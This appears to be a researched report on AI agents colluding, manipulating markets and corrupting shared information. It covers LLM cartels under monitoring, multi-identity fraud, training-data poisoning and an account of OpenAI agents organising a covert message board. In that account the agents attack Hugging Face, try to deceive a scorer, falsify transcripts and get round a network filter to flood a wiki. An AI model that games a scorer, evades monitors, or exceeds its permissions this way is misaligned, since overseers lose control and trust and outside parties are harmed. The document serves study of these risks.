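In the simulations so far, agents had to infer one another's plans from prices and trades. Real agents will often be able to message one another, and some will share an operator. Messages help independent agents reach an agreement, but agents run by the same operator don't need one.

### What messages add

Suppose two sellers compete for one order a week. The goods cost each of them $60, and the customer will pay up to $90. If they undercut each other, the price falls towards $60. They could instead take turns winning the order. This week one asks $90 and the other $91, next week they swap, and each earns $30 every second week. To learn this from prices alone, both would have to happen to choose the same pattern, but if they can talk, one message can be enough to agree on it.

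Messages can also help a group work out who cheated. Tran and Yu instructed LLM traders to punish cheating, but the traders saw only total orders and kept mistaking random trading for cheating. With messages, each could have reported its own order after a suspicious price move. A cheater could send a false report, though, so this works only if traders can check the reports later, for example against published trades.

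Talking does not change what an agent earns by cheating. A seller that has promised to ask $91 can still ask $89 and take the order. C, D, N and δ in the cartel formula all stay the same, so in theory messages help agents settle on a cartel that was already stable but cannot make an unstable cartel stable.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites work by Fonseca and Normann (2012) in which human subjects used communication to keep colluding even when they knew which round was last. In theory, a known last round rules out collusion. Nobody can be punished for cheating in the last round, so everyone will cheat then, which leaves no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

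### LLM sellers with a message channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers in a market for an unspecified metal. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could post one offer and trade at most one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two.

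The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its company's profit, but did not suggest colluding. In the basic version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it before the next round. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers treated $90 as the competitive price.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
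|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

The last column divides total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost, so it is only approximate.

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and they mentioned coordination more often in their private reasoning. It is less clear that buyers paid more. The average price was $2.81 higher when sellers could exchange messages, but there were only ten sessions per condition and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

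The sellers who could talk also earned less on average, apparently because they sold far fewer lots. They agreed to hold out for high prices, which the buyers often refused to pay. Towards the end of the sessions, these sellers were profiting from more of their high asks, so a longer game might have favoured them.

The $90 benchmark is also questionable. With five identical sellers and five identical buyers, all five lots would sell at any price between $80 and $100, so standard theory does not single out the midpoint. A price of $96 is better for sellers than $90, but it isn't evidence of collusion by itself.

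Agrawal and colleagues compared seller models in separate sessions, with both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as buyers. The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when they all ran on Claude, which more readily lowered its price to close a sale. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37 and earned the highest total profit of the three groups. The intervals for the three groups overlap.

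#### Pressure from a superior

In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a message from the company's chief executive, who warned that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if margins were not healthy. Prices rose by almost $6. One seller urged the others to "hold firm on higher asks for now".

Because the chief executive's score did not depend on how much an agent sold, each seller had a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have been reluctant to lower their prices rather than colluding.

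#### Oversight

In other sessions, the instructions warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and another LLM read all their messages. If it gave them its top score for collusion, every seller could send no more than five characters per message from then on.

Oversight lowered the average price by more than $4, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. However, the price with oversight was about the same as in the sessions without messages, so losing most of the message channel could explain the whole drop. The experiment does not separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the warning.

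Some sellers looked for ways around the rules. One planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing", and another used the few characters it was allowed to tell them to "wait". Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Agent Says Yes* that agents may also be able to coordinate through messages whose meaning a monitor misses. When the sellers faced pressure from the chief executive as well as oversight, the price was as high as with pressure alone.

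Models differ in how they respond to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a pricing game between two firms in which an overseer logged the agents' decisions, asked for one revision, or vetoed them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three forms of oversight. A company that switches to a new model therefore cannot assume that its old safeguard will still work.

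### Price floors and turn-taking in an auction

The most explicit examples of agents agreeing on prices come from a weaker source, a LessWrong forum post called *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*. Three LLM buyers and three LLM sellers took part in eight rounds of sealed bidding. They could message each other, but their instructions did not mention coordination.

Sellers used the quoted messages in both ways described above, to agree on a pricing pattern and to identify who departed from it. They proposed minimum prices and asked one another to confirm them. A GPT-4o agent suggested taking turns, with one seller asking 70 and the other 71, then swapping in the next round. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent named a seller whose "aggressive pricing" was hurting the others, and later reported that the group had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

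OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with 13 models tested. These percentages deserve less weight than the messages themselves, for several reasons:

- The post has not been through peer review, and o3 was itself one of the models under test.
- The post gives no comparison of prices with and without messages, so it does not show how much the agreements cost buyers.
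- Some of the high scores went to deals between a seller and a buyer. In one, a Claude Opus 4 seller asked 40 and the buyer bid 64, for a price of 52. This bypassed the sealed bidding, but it otherwise looks like ordinary bargaining.
- The instructions called each agent "solely" an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have led agents to treat the law as someone else's job.

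The author suggests testing agents whose instructions explicitly forbid price coordination, but does not report such a test.

Two LLM sellers in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* settled on prices above the competitive level, and Neves and Bussmann (2026) also found that communication strengthened this behaviour. The agents even imitated concern about collusion, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*. An agent that writes about obeying the law may therefore still charge a collusive price.

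### An agent that learned to mislead another trader

A trader can also profit by sending messages to agents outside its group. The computer scientist David Byrd has studied how this might happen without anyone planning it, including in *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025). An earlier preprint, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), describes an experiment with two agents in a simulated stock market.

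One agent learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and a number from −1 to 1. A small LLM turned that number into a negative or positive social media post about the share. The agent had no information about what the number meant. About once a minute, the other agent read a sample of recent posts, then bought if their tone was positive and sold if it was negative.

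Byrd first had both agents trade without letting the learning agent post. When it could post, its average profit per hour of trading rose from $533 to $803, and the other agent's average loss grew from about $17 to $20. Byrd concludes that the learning agent had discovered how to steer the other agent's trades to its own benefit.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The other agent's extra losses accounted for only about 1% of the learning agent's extra profit. The rest came from recorded Nasdaq orders that Byrd replayed to represent the rest of the market, and these cannot react to manipulation as real traders might. For most of the nine shares and funds, profits also varied by well over $1,000 between trials.

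The experiment does not measure how often agents join or resist a manipulation, because neither agent had that choice. The learning agent could not know that it was misleading anyone, and the other agent followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to ignore the posts. Li and colleagues instead told some of their agents to organise a pump-and-dump, and a safeguard that checked each request separately failed to contain the scheme.

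### One operator behind many sellers

An operator that runs several sellers can make them look like competitors. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with 12 LLM sellers and 12 LLM buyers. In each of 50 rounds, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation. The buyer could buy at most one car and learned its true quality only after paying.

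A single deceptive agent ran three, six or nine of the sellers. All of its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better. It wrote the listings in different styles, such as formal, casual or technical, so that they seemed to come from unrelated people. A buyer who believed one of these cars was in mint condition and paid $45,000 for it would lose $40,000.

After each purchase, the buyer could vote for or against the seller. A seller's reputation was the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the deceptive agent's identities fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new identity that started at 0.8, so the votes exposed individual identities but never the agent behind them.

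#### What happened to buyers

Buyers avoided most of the fraud. The deceptive agent received less than 5% of all revenue when it ran three fraudulent identities (a quarter of the sellers) and 10–17% when it ran nine (three-quarters). Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash avoided more of the fraud than those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Honest trade also suffered. Bids fell from about ten per round with three fraudulent identities to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers turning down suspicious listings, but part of the drop may come from having fewer honest sellers. If each seller has one listing and a buyer sees five listings at random, the chance of seeing no honest listing is zero with three fraudulent identities and 16% with nine.

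Honest sellers' reputation scores stayed close to 1 while those of fraudulent identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not make full use of this information. Karten and colleagues therefore gave some buyers extra instructions to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the description against the seller's reputation, and look for patterns across listings. With six fraudulent identities, these instructions cut the deceptive agent's share of revenue by roughly 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

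#### Training a buyer to spot the fraud

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. They rewarded it for detecting fraud, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy, and increased the number of fraudulent identities from three to about seven as it improved. Its detection rate still rose from 88% to 92%.

This is a modest gain, especially since the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. Caution also had a drawback, because the trained buyer bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time. The opposing agents did not learn during training, so the result does not show how the buyer would cope with a fraudster that changed its listings in response.

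### Sellers that undercut each other below cost

Agents in another part of *Agent Bazaar* had the opposite problem. Five LLM firms sold identical goods that cost them $1 each, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they happened to see. The firms could set prices and order stock but could not send messages. A firm that ran out of money left the market for good.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those running on GPT-5.4 went bankrupt within 365 simulated days. These firms had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Customers benefited only until the survivors raised their prices to about three and a half times the cost. None of the firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their price settled at about $1.94.

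These results do not refute the Calvano study, because the markets differ. In the Calvano market, a firm that charged more than its rival kept some of its customers, so firms had less to gain from undercutting. But the bankruptcies show that LLM sellers won't necessarily move towards high prices on their own. The outcome depends on the model and on how easily customers can compare firms. When customers could see all five firms, more than 65% of them went bankrupt with every model, even if all the firms had instructions not to sell below cost.

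Those instructions also told firms not to follow competitors' price cuts. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen to play this stabilising role, and the share of other firms that survived alongside it rose from 0% to 68%. The average price settled near $2, twice the cost of the goods. This may be better for customers than a market that collapses into monopoly, but a cartel would give its members much the same instructions, so regulators might struggle to tell a stabilising firm from a cartel member.

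### Agreement or common control?

In the Kyle market, a trader that departs from the shared plan gains less than its partner loses, so the pair's total profit falls from $0.530 to $0.497. The lower total does not deter an independent trader, but a single operator running both accounts would lose money by departing from the plan, so it would keep both to it without any threat of punishment.

Coordination also scales better under one operator than among independent agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient LLM sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price when there were three of them, 11% more with four, and only 3% more with five. Each new cartel member is another seller that might undercut the others, but an operator can add a tenth account as safely as a second because it controls them all.

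An operator that runs many agents is also a single point of failure. Cutting off its access or changing its instructions stops all its agents at once. An authority may have to deal with several companies to stop a cartel of independent sellers. However, the sellers in the Agrawal experiment also had a single point of failure, because they all relied on the same message channel.

To stop an operator, an authority must link its accounts to one another and then to the operator. Banning the accounts one at a time achieves little, as the deceptive agent in *Agent Bazaar* was already discarding identities when their reputations declined.

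An outsider may also be able to steer agents that belong to other people. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in commerce between LLM agents, describes how one compromised agent could send other agents instructions that make them forward the same instructions. An attacker could also use false news to make many agents built on similar models trade in the same direction. Neither attack requires an agreement or a set of accounts. Blocking the attacker might not stop the instructions from spreading, because agents that had already received them could keep passing them on.

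## What did 1,200 OpenAI agents do with a shared message board?

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to write to one another. Within five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the repository of AI models.

Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the source of all three figures above. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period and the company's response.

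### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI supplied the software packages the agents needed through a shared store called Artifactory. The store did not isolate its users from one another, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched and leave something for them to find.

Agents first used the store this way in training. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a file it needed for its task, so it left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By the end of May, OpenAI's agents were also leaving one another messages on a German wiki.

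OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the store as a message board during the same cybersecurity test, ExploitGym. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

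| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board at about 23:00. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 July | A second agent takes over the founder's work and starts assigning tasks to others. |
| 10 July | Agents begin trying to get private data from Hugging Face. |
| 11 July | One agent finds a way into Hugging Face's systems and tells the others. Hundreds drop their other projects to join in. |
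| 12 July | At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stop running at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible. It says so publicly the next day. |

Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning, so the attack may have faded for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences.

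OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly by chance. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack.

### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had worked for hours and concluded that the task had no solution. It then created a folder in the store and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. Any agent looking through the same folders could read the request.

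Many agents were looking at the board because they too were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger computing budgets were also more likely to take part, because they had more time to search for a way around their task.

More than half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked a question or made a request. The agents invented conventions as the board grew. One created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long to read easily, and others copied it. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Nineteen agents then adopted cryptographic signatures to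 prove who had written a message, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

#### Handing over and dividing the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could continue the research. The new agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name, complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and started assigning work.

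The agent PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It was influential but not in command, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

To avoid ruining one another's work, agents named owners for shared files, asked others to hold off, and let anyone veto a plan. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The veto system worked less well when an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and treated silence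 as consent.

#### Persuading agents to give up their own runs

Some experiments were useful to the group but likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer to run these experiments.

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to disable the program it was supposed to be working on, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A could no longer get a passing score, that the result could "save hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote in its reasoning that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead with the experiment. A different volunteer tested a way of restarting its machine and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

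These agents had much less reason to cheat one another than members of a cartel do, because one agent's passing score did not lower another's. Many also believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," wrote one agent that had a very large budget left. "Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues saw no agent try to benefit from the group's research while steering others towards its own task.

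### An effort to mislead the scorer

In each ExploitGym task, an agent attacks a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Soon after the board opened, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything.

However, the agents had read the paper that introduced the test, and concluded from it that a second check would examine the transcript, the record of each agent's actions, and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flag.

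PHASEONE[big] assigned agents to three approaches: replacing the practice program with an easier one, altering the transcripts, and interfering with the scoring. This research made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. It led to the attack because agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents' stronger motive was to understand the scorer. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. These counts support their view but don't settle the question, because most agents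 gave both reasons and an AI model sorted the agents by motive. Either motive would have led to a score that misrepresented what the agents could do.

#### Which records the agents altered

Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contain a false result or show a different command from the one that ran. In one test, a command that should have produced "REAL" appeared to produce "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small trials like this, and no agent succeeded in deleting an earlier action from its transcript. The researchers say they may have missed more skilful tampering.

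OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with false results in transcripts OpenAI itself supplied. The two reports may refer to different records, but neither explains the discrepancy.

Agents also replaced a trusted program in the shared store with their own version under the same name, so anyone who later requested the original could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anyone's task had run the false copy. At Hugging Face, an agent submitted a harmful change to private code and described it as routine diagnostics, but nobody merged it.

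Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative. Such objections rarely changed what the group did. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but continued, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

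### Where the cooperation came from

OpenAI did not instruct the agents to work together. But it had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to settings where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channel and training reinforced the behaviour. Serious examples, such as passing on data that an agent was not meant to share, became much more common as training went on.

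The agents were also very similar to one another. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that looked too cryptic to understand on their own, perhaps because sender and reader were near-copies working on similar problems. Once on the board, agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

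The incident therefore shows, as simulations could not, that separate agents can organise themselves on a large scale in a real system that others rely on, without any person arranging it. It is much weaker evidence about markets. A few agents traded favours, but none were competing for customers or profits, and all had the same operator and compatible aims. Agents working for rival firms would start with less in common and would have something to gain by deceiving one another. They would also face the cheating that limits cartels, a problem these agents largely avoided.

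### How reliable the evidence is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not check OpenAI's account of the training runs in May or of what agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

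For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them almost 1,200, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. The figure of 1,200 agents is therefore fairly reliable. The message total is more approximate, because one table lists about 63,000 messages, excluding files, while the categories in another add up to about 70,000.

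The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It overlooked data and invented differences between sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked about the harmful change an agent had passed off as diagnostics, the model suggested the change was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

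OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some editing decisions to help keep companies willing to invite outside investigators.

These weaknesses cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives and skill than on the basic events. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, and OpenAI had strong reason to deny responsibility if it could.

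### A warning or an accident?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the incident the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and an "unprecedented event", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. OpenAI warns that criminals will deliberately build groups of agents like this one, and says organisations should prepare for attackers that share discoveries and try many routes at once.

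In the same report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

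Others took a less dramatic view of the agents' behaviour, or of OpenAI's account of it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. He said this a month before Wijk and colleagues reported that many agents knew the attack was out of bounds. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins dismissed OpenAI's first announcement as more publicity than apology.

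The cautious reading is more convincing about the attack than about the message board. The attack depended on unusual conditions, including a test that asked agents to break into software. But agents had been improvising message boards since May, when one simply needed a missing file for a training task. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. This board continued after most of its users stopped running. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the old messages and adopted the signature scheme the first group had invented.

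## How can groups of agents corrupt databases and communication systems?

People who look up a restaurant's rating or a fact in an encyclopedia rarely check the entries behind it. They assume that the contributors are mostly honest and mostly separate people, and that somebody removes the mistakes. A group of agents can break these assumptions by outvoting honest contributors, planting false records that other systems copy, or adding entries faster than people can check them. In a communication system, a group can fake agreement, bury other people's messages or pressure one person.

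### Outvoting honest contributors

Suppose 100 customers have rated a kettle. Twenty gave it 2 stars, 60 gave it 3 and 20 gave it 4, so the mean is 3.0. The manufacturer's agents then open 50 accounts and use each one to give the kettle 5 stars. The mean rises to (300 + 250)/150 = 3.67.

The site could instead show the median, which is the middle rating when all of them are in order.

| False ratings of 5 | Mean | Median |
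|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 50 | 3.67 | 3 |
| 80 | 3.89 | 4 |
| 99 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 101 | 4.00 | 5 |

The median stays within the range of honest ratings, here 2 to 4 stars, as long as honest ratings outnumber false ones. With 101 false ratings, the false ones are the majority, and the median jumps to 5 stars, which no honest customer gave. It then misleads buyers more than the mean does.

The median helps most when entries have no upper limit. If nine drivers report a fuel price of $2 and an agent reports $102, the mean is $12 but the median is still $2. The median helps less when honest people disagree. Suppose the kettle's honest ratings had been ten 1s, twenty 2s, forty 3s, twenty 4s and ten 5s. The mean would again be 3.0, but 50 false ratings would move the median to 4, which is further than they would move the mean.

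A site that combines many people's entries should therefore use a rule that limits how far a minority can shift the result, such as taking the median. Such a rule also hides some information from honest users. If 51 people give a product 5 stars and 49 give it 1, the median is 5, and a buyer who sees only that number won't learn that almost half of the customers hated it. Showing the full spread of ratings avoids this but makes false ratings more visible.

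A rating system that relies on honest ratings outnumbering fake ones fails if accounts are free, because a manufacturer can open 101 accounts to outnumber 100 honest ratings, or seven to outnumber six. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can practically always pose as many.

Sites can make votes expensive instead, for example by accepting ratings only from buyers. At $30 a kettle, 101 ratings would cost $3,030. But a manufacturer that buys its own kettles gets most of the money back, so if the site charges sellers 15%, the ratings cost it about $455. The rule also excludes honest customers who received the kettle as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

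### Planting records that other systems copy

In 2008 a student added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and a book repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors could then cite those sources as evidence for it, as Eric Randall recounted in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014). A group of agents could deliberately add false claims to hundreds of articles and write the web pages that seem to confirm them.

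A rule that requires several sources to agree can fail when the sources copy one another. Suppose a database of businesses accepts a new phone number once three sources list it. An agent plants a false number in one local directory, and two larger directories copy it. The database then accepts the number, although the agent planted it in only one source.

Checking sources takes Wikipedia's volunteers a lot of time. Diff's *The impact of AI and fake news on Wikipedia* (2025) reports on a meeting of German-speaking Wikipedia editors, where one explained that AI-generated articles often contain invented facts and cite publications that do not exist. A reviewer can catch an invented book by looking up its ISBN, but has to do this for every reference. The editors were discussing AI-generated text in general, not coordinated groups of agents, which could produce far more of it.

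#### Documents in training data

An LLM learns from a vast collection of text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit or create. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make the largest models very hard to influence.

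Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They planted documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared but otherwise behaved normally. Planting 100 documents did not reliably produce this effect. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

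One person could write 250 documents, so this attack does not need a group of agents. Agents would be more useful for getting the documents into the training data, for instance by spreading them over many sites and wording each differently so that duplicate filters miss them. The experiment did not test this step because the researchers added the documents to the training data themselves.

The result also doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to teach a model a false claim. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted what the model learned about it. Thousands of honest documents would contradict a false claim about a well-known vaccine. The number of false documents needed would probably grow with the number of honest ones, which makes obscure subjects easier to target.

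#### Websites written for chatbots

Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so a false page can affect their answers even if they were never trained on it. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. He had chosen a subject on which no other page could contradict him, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

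The best-known large-scale attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so some researchers think it is mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

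A later study, *LLM grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less influence in four chatbots' answers to questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda website, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard's test included prompts that assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up, which helps explain its higher figure. The later study probably better reflects what ordinary users see, but both suggest that false pages have the most influence when few other pages cover the same subject.

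#### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance record lists who added an entry, when, and from what source. In the phone number example, it would show that the three directories count as only one source. It would also let editors remove every copy once they discovered the mistake.

Provenance records do not show that the original source was right, and agents can supply a complete record for something they invented. Stricter provenance requirements also place a greater burden on honest contributors. Someone who adds a fact about a corrupt official may not want to give their name. A developer that trained its models only on established publishers would exclude most of the Pravda network, but also honest blogs and much of what people write in languages with few such publishers.

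### Adding entries faster than people can check

OpenAI's agents left one another answers on a German wiki that was almost abandoned. People had edited it about 20 times in the previous decade, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report that made the case public. The agents had to answer a series of research questions using the web. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for later ones. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so a posted answer could save them research they didn't have time to do.

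OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not to write to it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they probably got around this restriction. Browsers normally use one type of request to fetch a page and another to submit changes. OpenAI's network filter blocked most requests of the second type, but the wiki's software, more than 20 years old, also accepted edits sent as requests to fetch a page. Willison notes that nobody has explained how the agents found this wiki.

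The moderator first noticed unwanted pages on 2 June and deleted them. Activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days, more than one a minute. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent posted a notice about this and pointed to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", which would be among the last to be deleted.

For the next five days, agents added roughly 400 pages a day while the moderator removed about 100, according to Business Today (2026). Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own list of links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July, but Business Today reports that the clean-up took another five weeks and tens of hours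 of work in total.

The agents took over the wiki by flooding it with edits, and the main victim was the person who had to clean it up. None of these reports describes agents falsifying the wiki's older articles. On a busier site, the same number of edits could hide a few harmful ones among thousands that are merely pointless.

#### How firmly are the edits traced to OpenAI?

The researchers behind collusion.wiki attributed the edits to OpenAI before the company had said anything in public. Most of their evidence was suggestive but had other possible explanations:

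- Many accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have chosen.
- Of about 17,000 edits that seemed to come from agents, 98.5% came from the internet addresses of Microsoft Azure. OpenAI rents computers there, but so do many other companies.
- Soon after an edit, the tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages usually read the same page. OpenAI's customers can trigger that tool too.

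The visits by OpenAI's staff are harder to dismiss. Visitors using 13 addresses registered to the company began looking at the agents' pages on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day.

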